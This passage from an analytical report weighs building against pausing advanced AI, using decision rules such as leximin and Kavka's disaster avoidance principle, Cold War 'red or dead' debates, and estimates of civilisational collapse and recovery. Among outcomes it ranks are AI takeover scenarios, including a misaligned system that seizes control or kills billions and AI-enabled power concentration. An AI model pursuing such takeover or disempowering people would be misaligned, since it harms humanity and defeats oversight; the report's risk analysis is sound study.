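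In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while superforecasters gave 1%. These figures are equivalent to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The chance of a war large enough to cause a collapse must be lower.

Bostrom hopes superintelligence could warn leaders about the consequences of their decisions and help countries coordinate to avoid war. It might also help them verify disarmament. But governments would have to trust the advice, and a country might instead use its AI to gain an advantage.

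AI could make war more likely. If it could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, a country might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and be tempted to fire first. Pearls and Irritations' *The greatest danger is not war* raises the possibility that AI-generated fake news could trigger a nuclear war. Automation could also remove people who might stop one. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

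The race to build superintelligence could also lead to war, since a country that expected a rival to win might attack before that happened. One participant in forecasts by the group Samotsvety (2024) thought war was somewhat likely, "due in large part to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A pause could ease the fear of a rival winning if countries trusted it. But the pause could itself start a war if countries suspected one another of cheating, or bombed data centres to enforce it.

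### Volcanoes and asteroids

Natural disasters are the clearest example of state risks, but they are the least likely to cause extinction. People have existed for about 300,000 years. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving that long would be practically zero, so the yearly risk from natural disasters must be far lower.

A collapse of civilization is easier to imagine than extinction. Geologists estimate that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, which is a chance of about 0.6% per century. The much smaller eruption of Tambora in 1815 ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following year. An eruption many times larger could cause a worldwide famine, though our ancestors survived an eruption of that size at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Asteroids are a smaller concern, because astronomers have found almost all the nearby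 ones more than a kilometre wide and expect none of them to hit Earth in the next century.

AI could improve warnings of huge volcanic eruptions and help people produce food without much sunlight afterward. It has no obvious way of making an eruption more likely, so volcanoes are the clearest example of a danger that lasts through a pause. They give weak support to the claim that AI would have prevented the disaster, because AI could do little to stop such an eruption unless it led to technology far beyond today's. Governments could also reduce the harm without better AI, for example by storing more food.

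### When a disaster counts against pausing

A disaster that kills everyone is the worst outcome of both building and pausing advanced AI, so the second-worst outcome of pausing can only be a collapse with survivors.

A collapse could happen while AI is being built, too. The table shows how the timing and cause of a disaster affect the comparison.

| State of the world | Building | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
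| Disaster strikes before AI could help | Collapse | Collapse |
| AI would prevent the disaster | No collapse | Collapse |
| AI would help someone cause the disaster | Collapse | No collapse |

The disaster counts against pausing only in the second row. In the first row, the same people die whether advanced AI is built or paused, and in the third, pausing saves them.

Each kind of outcome appears only once on a list, so one credible route to collapse in the first or third row is enough to put collapse on the list for building. Collapse then cancels out, as extinction did. A supporter of building can prevent this only by arguing that no collapse is credible on the way to advanced AI or afterwards. That argument might work for volcanoes if advanced AI were only a few years away and could protect the food supply. It is much harder to make for pandemics and nuclear war, which could happen tomorrow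 and which AI might make more likely.

But the two collapses might not be equally bad. A world with advanced AI might recover faster, but its weapons might kill more people. If the worst credible collapse under pausing were clearly worse than the one under building, it would count as a separate outcome and could still be the second-worst.

### Whether civilisation would recover

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts an irreversible collapse must explain why the survivors would permanently lose the ability to reorganise and rebuild. Heavy loss of life alone does not explain this. If a disaster killed 99% of people, about 82 million would remain, roughly as many as lived 2,500 years ago. At 1% growth a year, the population would return to 8 billion after about 460 years. At 0.1%, which is faster than the population grew for most of history, it would take about 4,600 years.

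In March 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69% chance that if the world's population fell below 400 million this century, it would exceed a billion by the year 3000. The other 31% includes late recoveries as well as failures, so it overstates the chance that people would never recover. But the population could recover without regaining advanced technology, and nobody has seen an industrial civilisation rebuild itself from so little.

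Survivors would start with advantages their ancestors lacked: crops that farmers had already bred, metal in abandoned buildings, and books explaining germs, electricity and engines. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and recover, recovery depends on how much survives and how long rebuilding takes. Preparation can improve both. The paper suggests collecting essential knowledge, and notes that the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway's Arctic islands holds more than a million seed samples.

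Survivors' main disadvantage would be that people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. A second industrial revolution might have to rely on charcoal, water power and deeper mines, which could delay it by centuries, but that is a weak reason to expect it never to happen. Mirror bacteria that stayed in the soil and kept killing crops would be a stronger reason, because the cause of the collapse would still be there when people tried to rebuild. Repeated nuclear wars could have a similar effect.

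Recovery is therefore more likely than not after most disasters of this kind, but a permanent collapse is credible enough to consider. The difference is enormous on an impersonal view. A collapse followed by recovery delays progress by perhaps a few thousand years, while one without recovery means permanent stagnation at a much lower standard of living than a ban on AI alone would cause.

On a person-affecting view, recovery matters much less because it would come too late for almost everyone alive today. The deaths make collapse worse than either stagnation in a free society or a worldwide police state. A nuclear famine that killed 6 billion people would still be less deadly than the purge or the sealed cities, and its survivors could govern themselves. A pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave fewer survivors than the purge, but it is harder to defend as credible because no known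 human disease has come close to killing that share of the population.

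## The Cold War argument over nuclear war and foreign rule

During the Cold War, people in the West argued over a choice much like the one between building and pausing advanced AI. Their governments could keep nuclear weapons and risk a war that might destroy humanity, or give them up and risk domination by the Soviet Union. People who thought Soviet rule was the lesser evil used the slogan "Better red than dead," which their opponents reversed to "Better dead than red."

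### Whether tyranny was better than annihilation

In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that tyranny was better than extinction because people could recover from it. Even if Communism were as bad as its worst enemies believed, later generations could improve it, just as people had eventually reformed or ended many dreadful tyrannies in the past.

Russell admired the American revolutionary Patrick Henry's demand for liberty or death, because Henry's death might have helped to win liberty for others. A nuclear war couldn't do that. It might end the species or leave scattered bands of looters, and at best it would produce harsh governments that rationed every necessity. Countries such as India, which wanted no part in the quarrel, also had not agreed to die for it. According to Worldview's *To the Summit-Reluctantly*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt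 similarly argued that people may choose between liberty and death for themselves, but not for the whole human race.

Russell was not a strict pacifist. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* notes that he supported the war against Hitler, and that after 1945 he thought it worth threatening the Soviet Union with war to bring atomic weapons under international control. He changed his mind about such threats once both sides could destroy the world. According to the article, he never advocated surrender in his 1959 book on nuclear war.

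The American philosopher Sidney Hook, who had debated Russell in print, set out the opposing case in *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a magazine symposium. Hook thought people's freedom to choose their own way of life and to refuse tyranny was at stake. He rejected the idea that survival justifies any moral compromise. He argued that even if everyone aboard a sinking ship will probably drown, that does not excuse bestial conduct in the rush for the lifeboats.

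But much of Hook's case was about consequences. He was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He warned that the West "may end up both Red and Dead", because disarming would encourage the Soviet government to refuse any reasonable agreement, and the Communist powers might later fight each other.

Hook also doubted that people could overthrow a worldwide tyranny. Resistance movements under Hitler had relied on countries that were still free or still fighting him. A Communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered rebels. This is a good answer to Russell, since nearly all the tyrannies that people had overthrown had foreign rivals.

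Some of those who wanted to disarm pointed out that Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, was milder than Stalin. Hook replied that this was irrelevant, because if nuclear war was the greatest evil, they would have refused to fight Stalin too. He was right about anyone who relies on maximin, which considers only how the outcomes rank.

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave the two dangers comparable weight in *The Future of Mankind* (English translation reviewed in Time's *Books*, 1961). He thought the atomic bomb threatened human life and totalitarian rule threatened everything that makes life worth living, so he would not rule out risking nuclear war to prevent totalitarian rule. Anyone who agreed with him would rank worldwide totalitarian rule alongside extinction as the worst outcome, rather than second-worst. This ranking assumes that life under such a regime is hardly worth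 living, but most people who lived under Stalin evidently wanted to go on living.

### McMahan's comparison

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jeff McMahan called the "red or dead" debate a great oversimplification. Each policy only changed the chances of nuclear war and Soviet rule, rather than offering a straight choice between them. The slogan might also be only a personal preference or a judgement about one's own country, but a nuclear war would also kill people in enemy and neutral countries and could prevent future generations from existing.

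McMahan still thought the two outcomes worth comparing, and judged war to be much worse for almost everyone:

- A war would probably kill most people in the United States and allied countries, and most of them would have found life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people in the Soviet bloc did.
- Survivors would lose their freedom anyway. McMahan cites the historian Michael Howard, who thought any American government that emerged after a nuclear war would have to be authoritarian.
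- For many people outside the West, Soviet domination might be no worse than the life they already had. McMahan asks whether it was better to be a dissident in 1980s Poland or in Iran under the Shah.

McMahan argues that an appeal to liberty doesn't reverse this ranking, because a nuclear war would override the wishes of everyone who preferred Soviet rule to death.

Considering future generations strengthened the case. Most people born under Soviet rule would not have existed without it, so it would not have made them worse off (the non-identity problem). The reason to spare them from it must therefore be impersonal. McMahan argued that, from an impersonal point of view, the existence of people with lives worth living matters more than their freedom from a domination that "could not be expected to last forever".

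McMahan also challenged the common view that it is bad to create miserable lives but not bad to refrain from creating happy ones. If creating a miserable person harms that person, then creating a happy person must benefit that person. Anyone who accepts a moral reason to benefit people therefore has some reason to create happy lives. McMahan admitted that this can't fully explain why extinction is bad, since failing to settle a second planet might deny life to just as many people yet seems far less terrible. Extinction would also end human culture and make living people's projects much less meaningful.

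"Dead" probably never meant extinction. McMahan reported in 1983 that most scientists thought a nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, but added in a note that research on nuclear winter had made extinction look more likely. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, says it is careless to call nuclear war an existential risk. McMahan's ranking doesn't depend on extinction, because a large war with survivors would still leave fewer people in the future, with worse lives.

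### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

Someone could agree that nuclear war was the worse outcome and still want to keep the weapons, if disarming made Soviet rule likely enough. In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka analysed the choice as one between deterrence, which carried a smaller risk of nuclear war, and disarmament, which carried a larger risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival power.

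Kavka argued that neither of two familiar rules suits this kind of choice. Expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so it requires figures that nobody had. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% chance of war and disarmament a 15% chance of domination, and ignore any other dangers. Count domination as 100 units of harm. If war is ten times as bad as domination, the expected harm is 20 units under deterrence and 15 under disarmament, so disarmament is better. If war is only five times as bad, the expected harm under deterrence falls to 10, making it the better choice.

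Maximin needs no figures, but it would favour disarmament even if deterrence had a one-in-a-million chance of war and disarmament made Soviet rule certain.

Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle instead. It applies under what he called two-dimensional uncertainty, when the chooser can confidently rank the disasters by badness and by likelihood but has no reliable figures for either. Under the principle, it is rational to pick the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. Kavka believed that Soviet domination after disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence. He therefore concluded that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds, even though it was more likely than disarmament to lead to nuclear war, the worse disaster.

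The principle has limits. McMahan quotes Kavka's concession that if nuclear war was likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope", and limiting the disaster's size would matter far more. The principle probably also applies only when the two disasters are about equally grave. Few people would accept a 9% chance of human extinction to avoid a 10% chance of losing one city.

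McMahan's main objection is that four probabilities matter, not two. The Soviet Union might have come to dominate the West despite deterrence, and nuclear war could have happened despite disarmament. The probabilities below are invented and are based on the assumption that the two disasters can't both happen.

| Case | Deterrence: war + domination | Disarmament: war + domination | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
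| A | 10% + 3% = 13% | 1% + 20% = 21% | Deterrence |
| B | 10% + 5% = 15% | 1% + 15% = 16% | Deterrence |
| C | 10% + 8% = 18% | 1% + 15% = 16% | Disarmament |

In every case, the four disasters, from least to most likely, are war under disarmament, domination under deterrence, war under deterrence, and domination under disarmament. Someone who knows only this order can't tell which policy is more likely to avoid disaster, so Kavka's principle can't be used to choose between them.

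McMahan preferred the principle that one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely. This holds only if the increase isn't significantly greater than the decrease and the policy has no other effects bad enough to outweigh the gain. Disarmament lowers the chance of war by 9 percentage points in all three cases, and raises the chance of domination by 17 points in case A, 10 in case B and 7 in case C. McMahan's principle therefore supports disarmament in case C and probably in case B, where Kavka's supports deterrence. But it requires a rough idea of how much the chances change, and Kavka didn't assume anyone had one.

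On this basis, McMahan concluded that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons and rely on other defences than to keep its existing policy. He left open whether a minimal arsenal, just large enough to deter a nuclear attack, would be better than either. He also accepted that deterrence might be rational if disarmament made Soviet domination almost certain. A contributor to *The Cold War and the West* thought it probably would, and argued that choosing "red" in practice meant accepting near-certain Communist domination in return for probable relief from the threat of nuclear war for a few decades.

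The risk of war under deterrence was also disputed. Russell wrote that American radar stations had mistaken flights of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and that a small monthly risk of war makes war almost certain if it continues long enough. Rendall similarly argues that nuclear deterrence cannot be sustained indefinitely. At 1% a year, the chance of war would be 26% over thirty years and 63% over a century, so a risk that looks small in any one year may not satisfy Kavka's condition for long. The Cold War ended without either disaster, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low, because a policy with a 30% chance of nuclear war would still avoid one 70% of the time.

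### What carries over to AI

Most of the arguments that extinction is worse than tyranny apply whatever the cause. They don't show which catastrophe is second-worst, because that requires comparing outcomes that people survive. Russell's point about recovery helps with that comparison, though, because it is a reason to think a tyranny that people could overthrow is less bad than one they couldn't.

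Later events supported Russell and McMahan about Soviet rule. Communist governments lost power in most of Eastern Europe in 1989, largely without violence, and the Soviet Union dissolved two years later. But this outcome depended partly on people who refused to use force. In October 1989 the East German security forces let about 70,000 protesters march through Leipzig, and a month later border guards in Berlin opened the crossings to a crowd. A regime backed by advanced AI might not need soldiers and guards who could refuse, though a regime that enforced a pause without advanced AI would. Hook's warning about a worldwide tyranny remains untested, since the Soviet Union never ruled the world.

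The choice itself may also be harder to undo with AI. McMahan pointed out that the United States could rearm if disarmament went badly, and a country that relied on deterrence could still disarm later. Governments can lift a pause unless it is locked in, but people might never be able to undo building a superintelligent system.

In the simplest version of the Cold War choice, only keeping nuclear weapons could lead to annihilation, so maximin was enough to favour disarmament. With AI, both options could lead to extinction. Hook's fear of ending up both red and dead makes the two cases more alike, because it means nuclear war was a possible outcome of disarmament too. If Soviet domination was also credible under deterrence, the two policies had the same possible outcomes: war, domination, or neither. Leximin would then rank the policies as equal, and only the likelihoods of those outcomes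 could give a reason to prefer one. Building and pausing would tie in the same way if every outcome, good or bad, was credible under both.

A supporter of building or pausing could instead use Kavka's principle, which at least accounts for beliefs about which dangers are more likely. But McMahan's objection is even more serious for AI, because there are more kinds of disaster and several could follow from either option. Someone might be confident that extinction is more likely if AI is built and that a police state is more likely under a pause, yet have no idea which option has the lower total risk. Someone who thinks building would very probably kill everyone has only the forlorn hope Kavka described of avoiding disaster by building. Kavka's concession would lead that person to try to avoid the worst disaster, even at a higher risk of tyranny.

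Enforcing a pause could also raise a moral problem that Kavka described in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. He argued that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention prevents an attack, even when retaliating would be wrong. Governments that threatened to bomb a secret data centre in a nuclear-armed country would face a similar problem. The threat might keep the pause in place, but carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

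## How the verdict changes with the ranking

With extinction at the bottom of both lists, five candidates for second-worst outcome remain.

| | Building | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Extinction | Extinction |
| Candidates for second-worst | Takeover with survivors, power concentration | Authoritarian enforcement, permanent stagnation, non-AI catastrophe |

Non-AI catastrophe here means a collapse that leaves survivors, since one that killed everyone would be extinction. This paragraph assumes that each candidate can follow only from the option it appears under. Leximin then rejects the option that has the worst of the five candidates on its list. If takeover with survivors is the worst, it is building's second-worst outcome, and pausing's second-worst outcome is something better, so leximin picks pausing. The order of the other four makes no difference, so someone who is sure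 that a worldwide police state is the worst of the five doesn't have to decide whether stagnation is worse than collapse.

### Counting the possible orders

Five outcomes can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, leaving out ties, and each candidate comes last in 24 of them. Pausing has three candidates, so it loses in 72 orderings, and building, which has two, loses in the other 48.

Pausing loses more often only because it has more candidates, so this doesn't mean that building has a 60% chance of being the better choice. People can change the number of candidates by describing the same dangers differently. If they merge authoritarian enforcement and permanent stagnation into "a ban that never ends", each option has two candidates and loses in 12 of the 24 possible orderings. If they instead split takeover into a sudden seizure and a gradual loss of control, and power concentration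 into a coup and a slow build-up of wealth, building has four candidates to pausing's three and loses in 2,880 of the 5,040 orderings.

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a 2026 essay about whether to pause AI or continue, warns against choosing by counting bad scenarios. In its example, a patient is deciding whether to take a medicine. Taking it could mean a longer hospital stay, pain and expense, while refusing it has only one bad result, death. A patient who chose the option with fewer bad results would refuse the medicine.

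The count also treats all 120 orderings as equally likely to be right. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this assumption, known as the principle of insufficient reason, essentially arbitrary. Having no reason to think one possibility more likely than another is not evidence that they are equally likely. There are also reasons to reject some of the orderings. For example, hardly anyone who cares mainly about existing people would rank stagnation in a free society below a takeover that kills billions.

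If the chooser judges each candidate outcome by its worst credible version, splitting a candidate changes the number of outcomes but not the verdict under a given ranking. The worst credible takeover leaves ten million people in sealed cities, and it keeps the same place in the ranking whether or not comfortable dependence on AI counts as a separate outcome.

### Five views and what leximin makes of them

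No writer discussed so far has ranked all five candidates. Several have said enough to suggest which one they might put at the bottom, but the rankings below are partly guesswork.

| View | Likely worst of the five | Leximin picks | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Takeover with survivors | Pausing | An "AI catastrophe" includes takeovers that people survive |
| Belrose | Authoritarian enforcement | Building | Permanent tyranny is worse than a takeover with survivors |
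| Davidson | Power concentration | Pausing | Human rule through AI is worse than any result of pausing |
| Supporters of a long pause | Takeover with survivors or power concentration | Pausing | The whole ranking |
| Bostrom's person-affecting view | Takeover with survivors | Pausing | The whole ranking, from the number of deaths |

Barnett accepted that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. If "catastrophe" here includes a takeover with survivors, then takeover ranks below authoritarian enforcement, and pausing is probably the better choice under leximin. Yet Barnett opposes an indefinite ban, because the evidence for a catastrophe seems too weak to justify a police state. Under leximin, the strength of the evidence doesn't matter once an outcome is credible enough to list. To defend building under leximin, Barnett would have to say that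 takeover isn't credible at all, or that the worst credible takeover is milder than a police state.

Belrose's position is harder to place because *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* describes permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe but doesn't say whether it is worse than a takeover with survivors, which would usually be one too. Belrose also thinks a pause could cause a takeover. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continued during a pause, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. A handful of AIs might gain immense power when governments lifted the pause. On this account, takeover could follow from either building or pausing, so it doesn't favor either choice, and the verdict depends on whether a tyranny that enforces a pause is worse than rule by a few people who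 control AI.

Davidson compares only the two candidates for building, and leans towards thinking that human takeover is worse. The table is based on the uncertain assumptions that he would also consider it worse than all three candidates for pausing, and that his comparison of averages holds for the worst cases. A regime that enforced a pause would also be run by people, so his worries about cruel and reckless rulers apply to it too, although it would have no AI workforce to replace its subjects. It would also lack much of the AI advice that, according to *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, could help human rulers avoid disastrous mistakes.

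Supporters of a long pause mostly compare its downsides with extinction. In a passage that Belrose quotes, Yudkowsky says governments should fear a war between nations less than a broken moratorium. He expects a broken moratorium to kill everyone, so his remark treats war as less bad than extinction but does little to rank outcomes that people survive. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares regard creating superintelligence as far worse than sentencing all of humanity to death. He adds that people in the United States survive for about 22 years on average after a death sentence, and that only 16% of these sentences end in execution. Scher and colleagues come closest to ranking survivable outcomes when they warn of authoritarian rule through superintelligence, but their warning is about how likely such rule is, not how bad it would be.

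Under Bostrom's person-affecting view, leximin favours pausing if the chooser ranks outcomes by how many existing people die, because the sealed cities involve the most deaths. This is consistent with Bostrom's own preference for moving quickly to human-level AI, because he calculates expected values instead of using leximin.

Four of the five verdicts favour pausing, but this is not a consensus, because Barnett and Bostrom, who account for two of the four, both argue against a long pause. Other views would give other results. For example, someone who agreed with Jaspers that totalitarian rule is as bad as extinction would look first at which options could lead to such rule.

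### What people disagree about

Some disagreements about the ranking are about values, some are about facts, and some are about which outcomes are plausible enough to list.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | How the answer affects the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Do possible future people count as much as existing ones? | Value | If they do, how long an outcome lasts can matter more than how many it kills |
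| Could a police state last for centuries without advanced AI? | Fact (durability) | If not, authoritarian enforcement moves up |
| Would a ruler with an AI workforce kill most people? | Fact (deaths) | If not, power concentration moves up |
| Would the survivors of a collapse rebuild? | Fact (recovery) | If so, collapse moves up, mainly on an impersonal view |
| Would an AI that killed billions spare anyone? | Plausibility | If not, the sealed cities leave the list |

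People can agree about every fact and still disagree about the ranking, sometimes because they have different things to lose. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have more reason to want superintelligence soon than people who are comfortable and expect to live for decades. Someone with a year to live could lose at most a year of life in any of the five outcomes, so their ranking would depend largely on what they wanted for other people. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. Concern for the worst-off people can therefore lead to the opposite policy from concern for the worst possible outcomes, which may surprise people who like leximin because it resembles Rawls's concern for the worst-off members of society.

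Evidence about how likely an outcome is may not change the verdict, because leximin uses the worst credible version of each outcome. Suppose historians showed that a police state without AI would have a 3% chance of lasting for centuries, not 30%. The ranking would stay the same if a 3% chance still made that outcome credible. To change it, they would have to show that such a regime could not plausibly last that long. Likewise, a better chance of recovery after a collapse makes no difference as long as a permanent collapse remains credible.

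Many of the sharpest disputes are therefore about how plausible each outcome is. In the discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a critic calls a sudden world dictatorship a "scary false alternative". The critic wants governments to monitor computing power, enforce existing laws on AI and commit to building an international system of regulation, and says none of this is a pause. A commenter in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* thinks the path to permanent totalitarianism is clearer than the path from self-improving AI to extinction, partly because totalitarianism doesn't require AI to be as intelligent. The commenter uses this to argue against heavy regulation. But building AI could also lead to a tyranny that relies on it, so the risk of totalitarianism is not clearly a reason to prefer building.

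People may also have different pauses in mind. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, reports that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible or whether it would help. A two-year halt to training the largest models could hardly lead to permanent stagnation unless governments extended it. Someone defending such a halt and someone attacking an indefinite ban may therefore agree about how bad each outcome is but be considering different sets of possible outcomes.

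### The lack of survey evidence

No published survey seems to have asked people to rank dictatorship, AI rule, collapse and extinction. The forecasting tournament and the 2026 survey of AI experts asked how likely various catastrophes were, but leximin requires judging how bad they would be. Polls that ask whether people worry about AI don't separate likelihood from severity, since people can worry about a danger because it is likely or because it is terrible.

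*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* offers some indirect evidence about the rule. In it, Sunstein describes research in which people chose a principle for distributing goods and services. Most rejected both maximising the average and Rawls's principle, which favours the worst-off. They preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein thinks sensible people might approach risks similarly. If so, many would use neither leximin nor a simple average, although distributing goods among people differs from choosing between possible futures.

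In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, which Bostrom cites for another purpose, more than two-thirds would give up no more than one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less time. People who imagine life in a police state or a sealed city may likewise underestimate how much its inhabitants would want to go on living, which is a reason to give a lot of weight to the number of deaths when ranking the outcomes. But illness is different from captivity, and a person who values their own life under a tyranny may still think the tyranny is a disaster for the world.

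A survey that asked for a ranking directly would have to describe the worst credible version of each outcome, including how many people die and how long it lasts. Otherwise some respondents would picture a mild dictatorship and others a purge. It would also have to ask them to assume that each outcome had already happened, so that they didn't rank an outcome as worse because they thought it was likely.

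### When an outcome can follow from either option

All five candidates could result from either building or pausing, so it is hard to defend assigning each to only one option, as this report has done so far. Dictatorship is the clearest example, since a ruler could gain lasting power by using AI or by enforcing a ban on it.

| Candidate | Original list | Route from the other option |
|---|---|---|
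| Takeover with survivors | Building | A secret project during a pause, or a sudden jump in capability after it |
| Power concentration | Building | A pause that exempts military AI |
| Authoritarian enforcement | Pausing | A harsh ban that governments impose after an AI disaster |
| Permanent stagnation | Pausing | A ruler who uses AI to stop any invention that could threaten the regime |
| Non-AI catastrophe | Pausing | A war or pandemic before AI could prevent it |

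The military route comes from Bostrom, who warns that a pause that exempts national security could push AI work from companies into the armed forces. The work would then be more secret and less subject to democratic oversight, and the risk of a coup or concentrated power could increase. The routes from building to a harsh ban and to stagnation are more speculative, but both require little more than frightened governments or a ruler who wants to stay in power.

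If an outcome is equally bad and equally credible under both options, it cancels out, as extinction did. The verdict then depends on the worst outcome that remains on only one option's list. The next table uses a plausible person-affecting order, from worst to least bad: takeover with survivors, power concentration, collapse, authoritarian enforcement and stagnation.

| Credible under both options | Worst candidate on only one list | Leximin picks |
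|---|---|---|
| None of the five | Takeover with survivors (building) | Pausing |
| Takeover | Power concentration (building) | Pausing |
| Takeover and power concentration | Collapse (pausing) | Building |
| Takeover, power concentration and collapse | Authoritarian enforcement (pausing) | Building |
| All except stagnation | Stagnation (pausing) | Building |
| All five | None | Neither |

The verdict switches to building if both of building's candidates can also follow from a pause. They probably can, because if a pause fails, people build advanced AI anyway. So the list for pausing contains everything bad on the list for building, plus any dangers peculiar to a pause. If there is even one such danger, leximin picks building, however the five candidates are ranked.

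This is a serious defect in the rule, because almost any precaution can fail. A driver can die in a crash with or without a seat belt, but only a belted driver can be bruised by the belt. If each kind of outcome appears once on each list, the deaths and serious injuries cancel out. Leximin then ranks going without the belt higher because of the bruise, even though wearing it makes death less likely. Counting outcomes once for each state of the world would handle this example better, because there are crashes in which the belt saves the driver's life. But the verdict would then depend again on how finely someone divided the states.

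A supporter of pausing could reply that building can also lead to the dangers usually associated with a pause. If all five candidates belong on both lists, the catastrophes give no reason to prefer either option, and under leximin the choice depends on milder outcomes. This reply is better than claiming that a well-designed pause would not fail, since few people could be that confident about an international agreement meant to last for decades.

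An indefinite pause that might one day end could lead to the same good futures as building, at least on an impersonal view. If every milder outcome also matched, leximin would not rank either option above the other, as in the Cold War case, and the chooser would have to rely on beliefs about likelihood, perhaps through Kavka's principle. A ban that could never end would lack the best of those futures. If the outcomes otherwise matched, leximin would rank building higher because of its best outcome, which is an odd result for a rule that people adopt to avoid the worst.

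### Outcomes that nobody has foreseen

The lists may also be missing important outcomes. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, can't justify preferring one large-scale strategy to another. The argument goes as follows:

1. Any outcome people can name covers many different futures. If a misaligned AI takes over, it might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave people 1% of the resources.
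2. There is also a catch-all category for everything that nobody has thought of.
3. No evidence determines how much weight each version deserves. Giving the paperclips 80% and the milder future 20% is no more justified than the reverse, so the chooser should consider a whole set of weightings.
4. One strategy is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every weighting in the set. If each strategy wins under some of them, the two are incomparable.

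DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, research on keeping AI systems from disempowering people. The table gives the range of values for each kind of future and the changes in probability in one example.

| Who or what controls the future | Range of values | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 0 to 1 | −2 percentage points |
| Benevolent people | 0.2 to 2 | +1 point |
| Malevolent people | −0.5 to 0.1 | +0.1 points |
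| Anything else | −0.2 to 1.5 | +0.9 points |

Suppose the value of a future under rogue AI is 0.7, under malevolent people −0.2 and under anything else 0. If a future under benevolent people is worth 2, the research changes the expected value by

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

If that future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because even well-meaning people would settle on poor values, the result is −0.0122, and the research is harmful instead of beneficial. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to choose one assumption over the other.

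The ranges also overlap. In most combinations malevolent people are worse, but rogue AI at the worst end of its range is worse than malevolent people at the best end of theirs. DiGiovanni says the figures are made up, and that this is meant to show nothing justifies narrower ranges. Wide ranges make incomparability almost inevitable, so someone who can defend narrower ones for a particular decision, such as whether to adopt a specific treaty, may avoid that conclusion.

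Leximin avoids the problem of weighting because it doesn't use probabilities, but it depends heavily on having a complete list of outcomes. A single unforeseen outcome that was worse than all five candidates and possible under only one option would decide the verdict. DiGiovanni also notes that people notice the possible outcomes that interest them or come up in their reading and conversations, rather than discovering outcomes at random. Most of the five candidates come from the writings of people already worried about AI. People can easily miss a serious danger, as when the 2022 tournament left out mirror bacteria.

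DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that not knowing whether the unforeseen outcomes favour building or pausing is no reason to assume they balance out exactly. Discovering one new danger should also change what people expect from the dangers they haven't discovered. The essay limits its conclusion to impartial comparisons of all consequences, so values such as honesty and compassion can still guide a choice. The argument also seems weaker against a person-affecting view that looks only a few decades ahead, though nobody has experience of superintelligence on that timescale either.

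### A reply that compares worst cases

*From Cluelessness to Clarity* was entered in an essay competition that offered $7,000 in prizes for responses to DiGiovanni's series, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional one (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026, *Announcing*). It reads DiGiovanni's standard as requiring one option to do better in every scenario, and objects that this test will almost always end in a tie, because the weaker option only has to do better in one. It proposes asking instead which option has the less bad worst case, and applies that question to pausing AI.

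Without a pause, the worst case in the essay is that developers build and deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. With a pause, it is that reckless developers do the same, and responsible developers release everything they have built up as soon as the pause ends. The essay rates these cases as equally severe, so its rule also gives a tie between pausing and not pausing.

The next step in leximin is to compare the next-worst outcomes, but the essay doesn't do this. It lists further downsides of pausing, including lost momentum and lost revenue, and says the further downsides of not pausing are the same catastrophe described differently. Applying leximin to those lists would favor building because a pause might lose companies money, which is the seat-belt problem again.

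The essay examines how far people could improve each worst case, and calls the limit the "floor". During development, they could test systems, monitor them and release them in stages. During a pause, they could write rules and build safety tools. This is a sensible addition because the lists aren't fixed. For example, a treaty that expired unless governments renewed it would make permanent stagnation less credible, and independent courts could make an enforcement agency harder to abuse.

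The essay leaves the question of which option has the better floor to people who know the industry better. It also suggests that if both options reach their floors, knowing what people did to improve each can give the chooser confidence in one. That doesn't follow, because people can work very hard on a danger and still leave it worse than another they barely touched.

### When removing one worst case creates another

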